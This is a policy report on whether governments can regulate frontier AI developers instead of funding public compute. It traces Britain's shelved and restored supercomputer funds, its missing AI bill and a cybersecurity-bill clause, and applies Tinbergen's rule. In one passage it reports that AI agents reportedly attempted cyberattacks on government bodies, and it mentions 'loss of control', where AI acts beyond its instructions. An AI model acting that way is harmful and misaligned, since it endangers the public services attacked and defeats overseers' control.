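# Regulating the most powerful AI developers or funding national AI computing: can one replace the other?

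## What are the two policies, and why are they set against each other?

Governments have two main ways to gain some influence over the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI). They can place legal duties on the companies that build it, or they can pay for their own computing power and share it among researchers, firms and public bodies. Advocates urge both on governments outside the United States and China, the two countries where nearly all of those companies are based. A law costs the treasury much less than a data centre, so it can look like a replacement for one. In 2024 Britain promised such a law and shelved computing funds within the same three weeks.

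### Compute, training and inference

Compute is the processing power, mostly specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run AI models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by more than 100 independent experts, describes how training works. A model is a network of simple processing units whose connections have adjustable strengths, known as weights or parameters. In pre-training, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Post-training then adapts the model to its uses, which takes less compute and a good deal of human labour.

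Inference is running a trained model to get answers or actions from it. Answering one question takes very little compute compared with a training run, but OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, serves around a billion people. Newer "reasoning" models also use more compute per question because they work through intermediate steps before answering. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split roughly equally between inference and research and development. Within research and development, most of the compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. How much compute a country needs therefore depends on what it wants to do with it. Running a finished model for the civil service takes far less compute than training a rival to that model.

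A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable in existence at a given time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey review the economics in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). Better algorithms halve the compute needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months, and chips improve as well, so a developer could spend single-digit millions of dollars in 2026 to reproduce a model that cost tens of millions in 2023. But that model would no longer be at the frontier. The cost of hardware and energy for a frontier model's final training run has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and on that trend a single run will cost more than a billion dollars by 2027.

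### Why so few companies can do it

Money is most of the explanation. Building one leading system from scratch already costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Developers also need chips to run experiments beforehand and to serve users afterward. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips costs three to five billion dollars and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power, though they take those figures partly from a consultancy's projections. Power and cooling take years to arrange. Researchers who know how to do the work are scarce, and much of their knowledge is held within the existing laboratories.

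OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, according to Epoch AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, expects the biggest US technology companies together to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters that year, or about 2 per cent of US GDP. Few governments spend anywhere near these amounts. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, the Center for a New American Security's index of state-backed AI projects, shows that outside the ten largest spenders, a country's disclosed total rarely exceeds a few hundred million dollars.

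Epoch AI estimates the compute of five frontier developers, all American or part of American groups, at the end of 2025. Measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip, OpenAI has about 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. These estimates are rough, and the range for Google DeepMind runs from 1 million to 2.5 million. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their hardware from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. The five developers' main foreign rivals are Chinese and include Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek. These three have released prominent open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public, so anyone with enough compute can run them.

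On the two figures below, countries other than the United States and China have between a tenth and a fifth of AI compute, depending on what one counts. According to CNAS, 90 per cent of the compute for developing and deploying frontier AI is in the United States and China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports an estimate from customs records that covers AI chips generally. It found that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China.

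### Duties on developers, money for compute

Binding regulation means duties that a law sets and penalties back. It differs from what mostly exists now. Twelve companies published or updated documents in 2025 on how they would manage the risks of more capable models, but most such risk management remains voluntary. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sorts the duties that a government might impose into four kinds. A developer would have to:

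- notify the government before a frontier training run;
- inform it about physical security and cybersecurity;
- report large data centres and large foreign cloud-computing jobs;
- share the results of safety tests.

Such laws usually pick out their targets with a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which the duties apply.

Regulation would target developers, rather than the many businesses that use their models, because developers determine what a model can do. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues make this point in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). For instance, whether a model can generate sexual imagery of children depends on its training data and safety tuning, and every product built on the model inherits the result. They define a "middle power" as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but whose market or influence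 gives it some leverage over how companies deploy models. Across twenty of these, including the European Union, they found that only 22 per cent of the relevant provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, none of the twenty legally required developers to evaluate their models. For most middle powers, regulating frontier developers would therefore be a new step rather than an extension of existing law.

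Public compute is computing power that a government pays for, but does not necessarily own, and allots to researchers, firms or public bodies. In *The Global Rise of Public AI* (2025), Ganesh Sitaraman and Karun Parek of Vanderbilt University describe governments that buy capacity from private providers, fund networks of universities, work through state-owned companies, or build and run the service themselves. Projects vary widely in size. CNAS lists a University of Cape Town facility with a grant of about $4.2 million, which is meant to serve some 100 researchers in its first year. It also lists an Abu Dhabi government cloud, operated by the American company Oracle, with a budget of $3.54 billion and more than 4,000 recent Nvidia chips.

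Two related terms are easily confused with public compute. "Public AI" is broader, covering models, datasets and applications as well as hardware, though Sitaraman and Parek explicitly exclude regulation from it. "Sovereign AI" refers to a state's control over some part of the AI it relies on, whether chips, data centres, models or data. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) counts 184 sovereign AI projects in 67 countries by the middle of 2026, up from one in January 2023. Public compute is the most common form, with infrastructure accounting for 59 per cent of the projects.

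### What each policy is supposed to achieve

Schwab and colleagues divide domestic AI policy into reducing risks and pursuing a fair share of the benefits, and say that the benefits are more pressing for many governments. Advocates of regulation talk mainly about the risks and advocates of public compute mainly about the benefits, but their aims overlap.

The main argument for regulation is safety. The dangers include AI helping people carry out cyberattacks or make biological or chemical weapons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. A law would make such precautions mandatory. Supporters of public AI also claim safety benefits. In *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025), Tan, Vincent and colleagues propose that public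 funders make access for auditors a condition of funding.

The most direct aim of public compute is to give researchers access. University researchers can seldom afford to train or host large models, and Vincent, Bau and colleagues (2023) add in *An Alternative to Regulation* that scientists who study commercial models may have no access to their internal workings. Finance ministries tend to hear about another aim, economic growth, which includes local investment, jobs, productivity, and start-ups that could not otherwise pay for chips.

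Independence from foreign suppliers has become a more prominent goal. Governments want to keep sensitive data at home and be sure of access for defence and intelligence, and some also want models that handle their own languages well. A concrete example of the risk came in June 2026, when an American export-control order led Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models worldwide.

Both policies are meant to build public expertise. Vincent and colleagues argue that building and running AI gives public institutions practical experience that hands-off regulation does not. A law would give officials a different kind of knowledge, because developers would have to report their training runs and test results.

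The last aim is to check market power. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. In *Policy 101*, a Harvard primer, Schneier, Hubbard and Nazir present public AI as a counterbalance to such corporate concentration. Sitaraman and Parek report the hope that a public service would force private ones to compete.

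The concentration may lie more in chip production than in frontier models or cloud computing. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures it with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which sums the squares of firms' percentage market shares and reaches 10,000 for a monopoly. American authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Use of frontier models scores only about 1,150, because a dozen providers share it, and cloud computing scores 1,410. Advanced chip packaging, an essential step in making AI chips, scores 8,100. If that is right, a public data centre that buys its chips would leave the most concentrated part of the supply chain unchanged.

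### How they come to compete

A government with enough resources could adopt both policies, and they compete only when something they both need is scarce.

The two policies compete most obviously for money. Woodward and Rogoyski give rough costs for countries without frontier capability. Independent testing of models, including the skilled staff to do it, would cost tens of millions of dollars a year. Domestic infrastructure to run capable models for government and critical services would cost from tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions. Testing is only part of what a regulator does, and at the low end of these ranges the costs don't differ much. The gap is much wider if a government wants a large national supercomputer, and trying to compete at the frontier costs billions, with the amount growing every year.

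Ministers and parliaments also have limited time. A bill needs a cabinet that agrees on its contents, lawyers to draft it and time in the legislature, and a supercomputer needs a site, a power supply, a supplier and rules on who may use it. Reaching agreement can take the longest. In October 2026 the British government was still struggling to settle how far its rules should go and which risks they should address (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). That month it added a clause to a cybersecurity bill that would give it powers over AI companies anywhere in the world (Smith, 2026, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*). Whatever the reason for that choice, a clause takes less parliamentary time than a separate bill.

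A government that wants compute usually has to deal with the industry it may also want to regulate, so the companies' goodwill matters. Nvidia supplies chips to 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects that CNAS tracks. The pilot of the National AI Research Resource, the American scheme for giving researchers computing power and tools, has run largely on donations from companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Ministers may fear that a strict law would lose them this help, or even access to the models themselves. Jonathan Reynolds, the British business secretary, told the BBC in December 2026 that a national AI law could cut Britain off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). He also said that it was "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks disappear (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI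 risks go away*). His warning about access is a prediction of how companies would behave, and it gives ministers a reason to avoid a law even when a tight budget would favour one because it is cheap.

### A strong claim and a weak one

People who say that a country can regulate instead of spending may mean either of two things.

The strong claim is that once the law binds frontier developers, a country no longer needs public compute. Tan and colleagues describe and reject a version of this claim, that governments can "simply regulate AI development" and skip the new infrastructure. The claim has to hold for every aim on the list, so it fails if even one aim is worth funding and can't be achieved through regulation.

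The weak claim is that a government short of money should regulate first. This claim is only about order, so someone can accept it and still think public compute is valuable. Whether it is right depends on how cheap and quick the law would be, whether a regulator could do its job without substantial compute, whether the law could be enforced against a company based abroad, and what a country would lose by waiting for public compute.

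The reverse claim is that public AI could replace regulation. The title of the paper by Vincent and colleagues suggests this, although they also present public AI as a complement to regulation. *Would Public Ownership Push Us Towards AI Sovereignty?* (August 2026), a post on a trade-law blog, compares public ownership with detailed regulation of private companies and concludes that regulation is better.

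## What happened when Britain promised regulation and cut computing funds?

The British government promised a law to regulate the most powerful AI developers in July 2024 and shelved funding for computing 16 days later, in August. Within a year it had found more money for computing than it had shelved, but the promised bill still had not appeared by December 2026.

### The pledges of 2023

In March 2023 the Conservative government promised £900 million for two projects. One was an "exascale" supercomputer, which can do a billion billion calculations a second. The other was the AI Research Resource (AIRR), a network of publicly funded supercomputers for AI. By the end of the year the sums had grown to £800 million for the exascale machine, which the University of Edinburgh would host, and £500 million for the AIRR, plus another £300 million that the government did commit to the AIRR, for a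 total of £1.6 billion. Accounts differ slightly on the timing. BBC News' *Government shelves £1.3bn UK tech and AI plans* dates the Edinburgh announcement to October 2023, while *UK Government Scraps £1.3bn Earmarked for AI and Tech Innovation* (Jackson, 2024) traces both of the larger sums to the Autumn Statement, the Treasury's budget update that November.

Peter Coveney, who directs a computational science centre at University College London, and Roger Highfield of the Science Museum welcomed the Edinburgh supercomputer. But they recall in *The UK can’t continue its shambolic stop-go approach to supercomputing* (2024) that it was unclear from the start where all the money would come from. Edinburgh still spent £31 million on a building to house the computer.

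Around the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, eight AI companies, including OpenAI, agreed to let governments evaluate their newest models before release. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute at the summit to do this testing, and later renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI). At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, the companies also promised to stop developing any system that posed severe risks they had not reduced. Both promises were voluntary, and Labour later wanted to make them law.

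### From the manifesto to the King's Speech

Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 election promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". After winning, Labour set out its programme on 17 July in the King's Speech, in which the monarch reads out the laws that ministers mean to pass. The government now said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". Jones (2026) calls this commitment somewhat more tentative in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*. Observers had expected the government to announce an AI bill that day, but it didn't.

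Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, described the bill on 31 July to executives from Google, Microsoft, Apple, Meta and other companies. Jackson relays the *Financial Times*'s account of the meeting. The bill would cover only large ChatGPT-style models, which a handful of companies make. It would make the existing voluntary agreements legally binding and turn the AI Safety Institute into a body at arm's length from ministers. Kyle assured the executives that it would not become a "Christmas tree bill", to which Parliament keeps adding more rules.

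This plan was modest, because the companies had already agreed to its substance. It would mainly have stopped them from backing out when a promise became burdensome to keep. Even so, it would have given Britain a legal right to something it had only with the companies' consent.

### £1.3 billion shelved

On 2 August, two days after Kyle's meeting, the BBC reported that the government had shelved £1.3 billion of computing funds: £800 million for Edinburgh and £500 million for the AIRR. The £300 million already committed to the AIRR went ahead and paid for machines in Bristol and Cambridge. According to the technology site The Register, a second phase of the Cambridge machine, which would have made it ten times faster, was in doubt.

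Kyle's ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), said it cut the money because the previous government had promised it but never put it in the department's budget. It said ministers were making cuts everywhere "in the face of billions of pounds of unfunded commitments". Andrew Griffith, the Conservative shadow secretary, disputed this, telling BBC News that officials had expected the department to underspend its budget that year.

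Both statements could be true. An underspend may cover a bill due in the same year, but it does not fund a supercomputer that takes several years to build and then needs power and staff. Coveney and Highfield, who disliked the decision and attacked the government's handling of supercomputing, agreed with the department that the shelved plans were underfunded and wrote that they had suspected as much.

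The new government probably made the two decisions separately, postponing the computing spending because it had no money set aside for it and retaining a promise to regulate that would cost it very little. DSIT's stated reason for the cut had nothing to do with regulation, and the department would have faced the same budget gap with or without an AI bill. The idea that ministers chose the cheap policy in exchange for dropping the expensive one is an inference. Ministers also did not claim that the country could do without the machines. On 26 July, a week before the news broke, Kyle had asked Matt Clifford, an organiser of the Bletchley summit, for an "AI Opportunities Action Plan", with infrastructure among its main concerns. DSIT pointed to that plan when it defended the cut.

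### How researchers and industry reacted

Most complaints were about losing time and people. The entrepreneur Barney Hussey-Yeo wrote that the decision risked pushing founders to the United States, and another businessman, Chris van der Kuyl, called it "idiotic". Sue Daley of techUK, a trade body, wanted new proposals quickly because other countries would not wait. The head of Edinburgh University, Peter Mathieson, sought an urgent meeting with Kyle.

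Coveney and Highfield called Britain's record a "stop-go shambles" and contrasted it with the United States, China, Japan, Germany and others, which had spent more than a decade planning for exascale machines. They also thought the previous government had misunderstood the computers it was buying, whose graphics chips can run simulations of weather, climate or blood flow as well as train AI models. Policymakers had nonetheless kept researchers who do conventional simulation at a distance from Isambard-AI, the AIRR machine in Bristol. Coveney and Highfield argued that scientists could not simply rent from commercial clouds instead, because clouds were too weak for the largest simulations, were very expensive when American companies ran them, and might leak confidential national data.

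Coveney and Highfield use such machines, so they had an interest in the outcome, but their point about simulation is still relevant to the comparison with regulation. The Edinburgh machine accounted for more than 60 per cent of the shelved money, and much of its work would have been ordinary science. Regulation could not have replaced that part of the funding, because even a strict law on frontier developers would not have helped anyone model a flood or a blood vessel.

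From August 2024 until June 2025, Britain had no AI bill before Parliament and no funding for the machines it had shelved. Researchers still had some support, because the government was still spending the £300 million. But DSIT's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) later reported that demand for the public machines routinely exceeded capacity, so researchers went elsewhere or chose smaller projects. It also reported that most of the systems would reach the end of their lives within 18 months.

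### The money returns

The government restored the money in the June 2025 spending review, which set departments' budgets for several years. WiredGov's *Spending Review 2025* (2025) gives the two main sums as £1 billion extra to expand AI computing twentyfold and a further £750 million for Edinburgh. In July DSIT included both in the Compute Roadmap, a plan to spend up to £2 billion by 2030. The AIRR would grow from 21 "AI exaFLOPS" to 420. One exaFLOPS is a billion billion calculations a second. The "AI" means that the figure counts the faster, less precise arithmetic that AI models can use, so it can't be compared directly with the speed of a conventional supercomputer.

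DSIT expected investment in the AIRR to rise gradually and pass £300 million only in 2029. A later government could cut it again, as Labour did in 2024, though this time the money is in the department's budget.

The Edinburgh machine that Labour restored looks much like the one it had cancelled. The university had said that the first would be 50 times faster than any computer then in Britain. *UK’s £750m supercomputer milestone as turf cut in Edinburgh* (2026), from EPCC, the university's supercomputing centre, describes the second as about 50 times more powerful than ARCHER2, the current national supercomputer. It would perform at least a billion billion calculations a second, making it an exascale machine like the first, for nominally £50 million less. Construction began in June 2026 and the site should be finished in autumn 2027. So in Edinburgh the cancellation mainly caused delay. The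 project went without funding for about ten months, and restarting design and procurement probably added to that.

The government also invests in companies through the Sovereign AI Unit, which Clifford's action plan proposed. The Unit has up to £500 million and works with the state-owned British Business Bank. Its fund opened in April 2026 and invests in British AI firms, with chips and computing as a priority. The Roadmap also reserves one share of the AIRR for firms the Unit supports and another for AISI.

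Then, on 8 June 2026, Keir Starmer's government published DSIT's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026), with a headline figure of £1.1 billion. The largest item was £750 million for a new AIRR supercomputer that mixes different kinds of chip. DSIT had four other main items:

- £120 million for hardware innovation;
- £80 million for skills;
- £18 million for research on hardware security;
- up to £150 million from the British Business Bank for a venture fund that the American investor Playground Global will run.

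These add up to £1.118 billion, which suggests that the headline figure excludes the £500 million Sovereign AI fund, although DSIT lists the fund in the same plan. DSIT describes the total as "public and private" investment in one place and as government support in another. About a third of it is for companies, training and research, so not all of the £1.1 billion is spending on public compute.

The UK government's official announcement, *A decisive shift to power British AI*, includes £400 million for specialised chips in the £750 million. Reuters' *UK sets out $1.5 billion AI hardware plan with supercomputer, chip funding* (2026) could give the impression that the two sums are separate, because it described the plan as building on the £400 million, which Starmer had announced earlier the same day. Some of the chip money was not new. It includes £150 million in advance commitments to buy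 novel chips for inference, and the government had already announced £100 million of that.

### Two machines at the same price

Edinburgh's supercomputer and the new AIRR supercomputer are separate machines, but they are easy to confuse because each costs £750 million and their official names are similar. Edinburgh's is the "new national supercomputer" and the AIRR machine is the "new national AI supercomputer". Hazell (2026), writing in *UK Sovereign AI* from the Bristol centre that runs Isambard-AI, calls the Edinburgh money "a second, separate £750m". Edinburgh's machine will replace ARCHER2 and serve science generally, with AI as one of its uses. The AIRR machine is for AI and should start work in 2030.

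It is harder to tell whether funding for the AIRR machine is additional to the Roadmap. DSIT had already promised more than £1 billion to expand the AIRR by 2030, and much of that money could go towards the new machine. Adding the Roadmap's £2 billion to the hardware plan's £1.1 billion may therefore count £750 million twice. The table shows how the main announcements relate.

| Announced | Purpose | Sum | Relation to the other sums |
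|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Exascale machine and AIRR | £900m | Same two projects as the larger pledges that followed |
| Autumn 2023 | Exascale machine, Edinburgh | £800m | Shelved in August 2024 |
| Autumn 2023 | AIRR, further expansion | £500m | Shelved in August 2024 |
| Before August 2024 | AIRR, first machines | £300m | Went ahead |
| June 2025 | New machine, Edinburgh | Up to £750m | Within the Roadmap's £2bn |
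| June 2025 | AIRR, twentyfold expansion | Over £1bn | Within the Roadmap's £2bn |
| July 2025 | Sovereign AI Unit | Up to £500m | Mostly investment in companies; fund opened April 2026 |
| June 2026 | Mixed-chip AIRR machine | £750m | Within the hardware plan's £1.1bn; possibly also within the AIRR's £1bn |
| June 2026 | Rest of the hardware plan | About £370m | Companies, skills and research |

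In June 2026 Cambridge launched Zenith, a £36 million upgrade of its AIRR machine with roughly six times the performance. But neither of the £750 million machines was running at the end of 2026, more than three years after the first pledge.

### The bill that did not come

By contrast, the government postponed the AI bill in 2025, and the King's Speech of 13 May 2026 announced 37 bills, none of them an AI bill. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *UK Regulatory Outlook May 2026* found no mention of any further AI regulation in the speech. The closest measure was a Regulating for Growth Bill, which would let businesses test AI products under temporarily relaxed rules.

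Labour did act on another part of the same manifesto sentence, the promise to ban the creation of sexually explicit deepfakes. The Crime and Policing Act, which became law in April 2026, makes it a crime to create or supply a tool for generating fake intimate images of people or images of child sexual abuse. Parliament could therefore pass binding AI law when ministers agreed on the harm and could describe the banned product, but ministers had no comparable agreement about frontier models.

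By the autumn, Andy Burnham had replaced Starmer as prime minister, and pressure for a law was rising. Breese describes two causes. AI agents from American companies had reportedly carried out or attempted cyberattacks on government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada. And Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, had resigned, accusing AI companies of failing to act responsibly.

At Labour's party conference, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said he was not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, meaning AI that would surpass human control. The country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, he said, and its copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there.

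Lawyers disputed the part about copyright. John Buyers of the law firm CMS told Breese that Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". A developer may train a model in Britain on material it owns or has a licence to use. Training on other people's work without permission risks a civil lawsuit from the owners but is unlikely to be a crime. Buyers thought Narayan was referring to the difficulty and cost of licensing vast amounts of text.

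The larger problem with the argument is that frontier models reach British users from abroad, and British copyright law does little about a model trained in California. Gregor Schmid of Taylor Wessing, another lawyer whom Breese consulted, pointed to the photo agency Getty Images' case against Stability AI, which makes an image generator. Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. The manifesto's promise was about the companies developing the most powerful models, and they do hardly any of their training in Britain.

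Narayan's point about infrastructure is weak for a different reason, because the government was trying to end the shortage he relied on. In the Roadmap, DSIT wanted at least 6 gigawatts of data centres suitable for AI by 2030, three times what Britain had, including one site of more than a gigawatt. Copyright law might change too. In spring 2026 the government said it "no longer has a preferred option" on AI and copyright. Neither obstacle was designed to control dangerous AI, and ministers could remove either for reasons unrelated to safety.

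Meanwhile, Britain still relied on voluntary access to the most powerful models before release, which ministers had to negotiate to keep. The 2024 bill would have secured that access. On 12 October, Narayan (2026) reported in a written statement to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, that ministers had spent several weeks working with the AI companies and the American government to maintain AISI's access. They succeeded, and AISI was testing models including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

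### A clause in a cybersecurity bill

The government did find another route in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already going through Parliament to protect services such as health, energy and drinking water from cyberattack. During 2026 ministers used it to seek wider powers over technology suppliers. In August they proposed that a senior minister could order companies in critical sectors to stop buying from a particular supplier, or to disable or remove what they had already installed. Martin (2026) reports in *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* that the supplier's name could stay secret. Ministers modelled the proposal on the earlier law against Huawei equipment in British mobile networks. By September, according to Howse (2026) in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*, they were also considering powers to restrict access to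 AI systems that seriously threatened national security.

In his October statement, Narayan addressed AI more directly, saying he wanted the bill to cover "loss of control", in which an AI system acts beyond its instructions, as well as ordinary cyberattacks. He mentioned reporting near misses, investigating incidents properly and sharing the lessons. A week later, on 19 October, the government tabled an amendment.

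As Smith describes it, the new clause would let the government inspect AI companies, test their systems and require developers to test their own models, with sanctions for those that refuse. It would reach foreign companies through their customers. If a British electricity company used an American model in its operations, the government could treat the model and its developer as a "critical supplier" to an essential service, which would bring the developer under the bill wherever it was based. The same could happen if the company used a product built on an open-weight model.

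This is much closer to the binding regulation in the manifesto than anything else the government had done. But the powers depend on a model being used in a service that the bill protects, so a developer could train a very capable model and offer it to the public without necessarily being subject to them. The clause also lets the government decide whether to act, whereas the bill that Kyle described would have placed standing duties on a known group of companies. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* notes that secondary legislation, the more detailed rules that ministers make under an act, will follow, along with a consultation with industry.

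Smith objects that the government introduced the clause at the last stage when Parliament could make substantial amendments, which left perhaps a single day for serious scrutiny of the country's first general power over AI developers. She also argues that Britain has no general-purpose AI developer of its own and needs quick access to foreign models, including for cyberdefence, so friction with their makers could make the country less secure. Her first objection is strong, because a separate AI bill would have forced ministers to explain which companies they meant and what they wanted from them. Her second applies to any British law on foreign developers and resembles Reynolds's warning about access.

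The House of Commons then considered the Lords' amendments to the bill on 24 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Four days later, the article still described the legislation as proposed.

### An international code first

Burnham turned to the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, for more general rules on frontier AI. He told the Labour conference that he would use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to put AI "centre stage" and then develop a "new global code". Such a code could cover more developers than a British law, and companies would have less reason to punish one country by withholding their models. But the G20 works by consensus, and its agreements aren't binding until countries write them into their own law. If Britain waits for the code, the duties that Labour promised in 2024 will probably not take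 effect before 2028.

That timetable counts against the claim that a government short of money should regulate first. The British bill would have been cheap, and its first version would have required little of companies beyond what they had already agreed to. Yet the government restored computing funding, finding well over a billion pounds, before any law was passed. The bill's delay had little to do with computing funds. Ministers could not decide which risks to cover, and some feared losing access to foreign models. A different government might have passed Kyle's two-part bill in its first year, but a treasury that postpones buying computers because a law is on the way relies on a date it does not control.

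## Which public aims can regulation reach, and which need spending?

If Parliament had passed Kyle's bill in 2024, AI companies would have had to let officials test their models, but Edinburgh would still have had no supercomputer. Economists have long recognised that a government with several aims can rarely achieve them all with one policy. How far regulation can replace spending depends on what the government wants to achieve and how much each policy contributes to it.

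### Tinbergen's rule

The economist Jan Tinbergen gave the problem a mathematical form in *Interdependence and Consistency of Economic Policies* (1952). Economists usually take a government's policies as given and calculate their effect on things like prices and employment. Tinbergen instead started with the values the government wants, its targets, and worked out which settings of its instruments, such as a tax rate or a spending programme, would produce them. Each target adds an equation to satisfy, and each instrument adds an unknown that the government can choose. With two targets and one instrument, a setting that satisfies one equation will satisfy the other only by luck. A government therefore needs at least as many independent instruments as independent targets.

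Two instruments that always move the targets in the same proportions are not independent, so they count as one. But a single statute can contain several instruments if the government can tighten one part without tightening the rest.

Del Rio and Howlett (2013) argue in *Beyond the “Tinbergen Rule” in Policy Design* that the rule is of little use outside the simplest cases, because policies interfere with or reinforce one another and governments add new policies to old ones. They point out that Tinbergen himself expected complicated policy to be "almost invariably" a mixture of instruments. But the simple version of the rule is enough to test the claim that regulation makes public compute unnecessary.

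### Stopping a harm and supplying a good

Tinbergen's rule gives the number of instruments, but not which instrument suits which target. Environmental economics can help with that choice. In *A Tale of Two Market Failures*, Jaffe, Newell and Stavins (2004) compare a factory that pollutes with a firm that invents something. The factory's neighbours suffer much of the harm from its pollution, so the market produces too much of it. The inventor captures only part of an invention's value, because rivals copy the idea and customers also benefit, so the market produces too few inventions. Governments usually limit or tax pollution and support invention with public money.

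Frontier AI involves both problems. If a model helps someone break into a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients suffer most of the damage. If a university group finds a way to detect such misuse, it can't charge everyone who benefits, so it may never be able to pay for the chips the work requires. A law can forbid developers from releasing untested models, but the research may need public funding because a law can't order someone to make a discovery.

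The market undersupplies research, not chips, since cloud companies will rent chips to anyone who can pay. That is a reason to spend public money on computing, but it doesn't show that the state must own the machines.

Regulation encourages some invention. Jaffe and colleagues note that firms required to cut pollution have a reason to look for cheaper ways to do it. A law requiring safe models would likewise push developers to invest in safety research, but they would still underinvest because competitors would get part of the benefit. Jaffe and colleagues call clean technology "doubly underprovided" without public policy, since polluters have little reason to buy it and inventors capture only part of its value. Safety research probably has the same two problems.

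They also warn that subsidising technology is a costly substitute for limiting pollution directly. Grist, an environmental magazine, cites several studies in which a carbon price combined with research funding was more cost-effective than either alone. But AI regulators have a harder job than climate regulators because they have no equivalent of a tonne of carbon to tax. They must rely on duties such as testing and reporting, whose effect on safety is harder to measure.

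### A worked example

Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that safety is S = 0.8r + 0.1c and researchers' access is A = 0.9c, where r is the amount of regulatory effort and c is the amount of public compute. Each unit of regulation then adds eight times as much to safety as a unit of compute, which helps a little by supporting safety research. Only compute gives researchers access.

The government wants safety of S = 8 and access of A = 9. Reaching the access target takes 10 units of compute, because 0.9c = 9. Those units also add 1 to safety, so regulation must supply the other 7, which requires r = 7 ÷ 0.8 = 8.75. Without any compute, the government could still reach its safety target by raising r to 10, but access would stay at zero however strict the law became.

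Now suppose that the law also makes developers give researchers some use of their models or chips, so that A = 0.3r + 0.9c.

| Policy | r | c | Safety (target 8) | Access (target 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No access duty** | | | | |
| Both policies | 8.75 | 10 | 8 | 9 |
| Regulation alone | 10 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Compute alone, enough for access | 0 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Compute alone, enough for safety | 0 | 80 | 8 | 72 |
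| **With an access duty** | | | | |
| Regulation alone, enough for safety | 10 | 0 | 8 | 3 |
| Regulation alone, enough for access | 30 | 0 | 24 | 9 |
| Both policies | 9.1 | 7.0 | 8 | 9 |

With the duty, regulation alone can reach the access target, but only at r = 30, which pushes safety to 24, three times its target. The extra safety would bring extra burdens, because r stands for inspections, paperwork, delays and limits on what companies may release. The government would be imposing three times as much of this as safety requires in order to get research access as a by-product, and companies would have more reason to keep their models out of the country. In practice, once developers submit every model for testing, requiring three times as many tests also achieves little.

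If the government uses both policies, the access duty cuts the compute the government needs from 10 units to about 7. So regulation can replace part of a computing budget even where it can't sensibly replace all of it.

The example ties the access duty to the rest of the law, but a legislature could instead write a strong access duty alongside mild safety duties. The statute would then contain two instruments, so under Tinbergen's rule it could reach both targets without public compute. Someone would still have to pay for the chips, however. The duty would work like a tax on developers, collected in computing time, and a government would have to be able to collect it from companies based abroad.

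The equations also assume that the two policies' effects add up. If public machines made inspectors better at their work, each policy would strengthen the other. Adding 0.02rc to the original safety equation, for instance, lowers the regulation needed from 8.75 to 7. The policies could also weaken each other if a government that relied on developers for cheap chips became reluctant to enforce the law against them. Del Rio and Howlett call the first case synergy and the second conflict.

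### Public AI instead of regulation

In the example, public compute alone reaches the safety target only at c = 80, eight times what researchers need. In *An Alternative to Regulation*, Vincent and colleagues instead propose that public bodies fund, provide and govern AI models that anyone could use, perhaps through a national AI agency or a public service that competes with private ones.

A public AI model is one policy option alongside direct regulation, trade policy, competition policy, tax incentives, and grants and contracts. Governments have experience choosing suppliers and bringing organisations together for large projects, as they did for the human genome. Citizens could use a public model and have a say in how it develops, whereas specialists usually draft industry rules. A public service could also set a minimum standard for AI services in a country, and researchers could examine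 the inner workings of its models.

Vincent and colleagues acknowledge that a government offering an AI service may become liable for what goes wrong, which a regulator avoids. They also say that public AI must be competitive with private options "or risk irrelevance", though an uncompetitive system could still build expertise, support science and help develop standards. Those benefits would do little to restrain a private developer.

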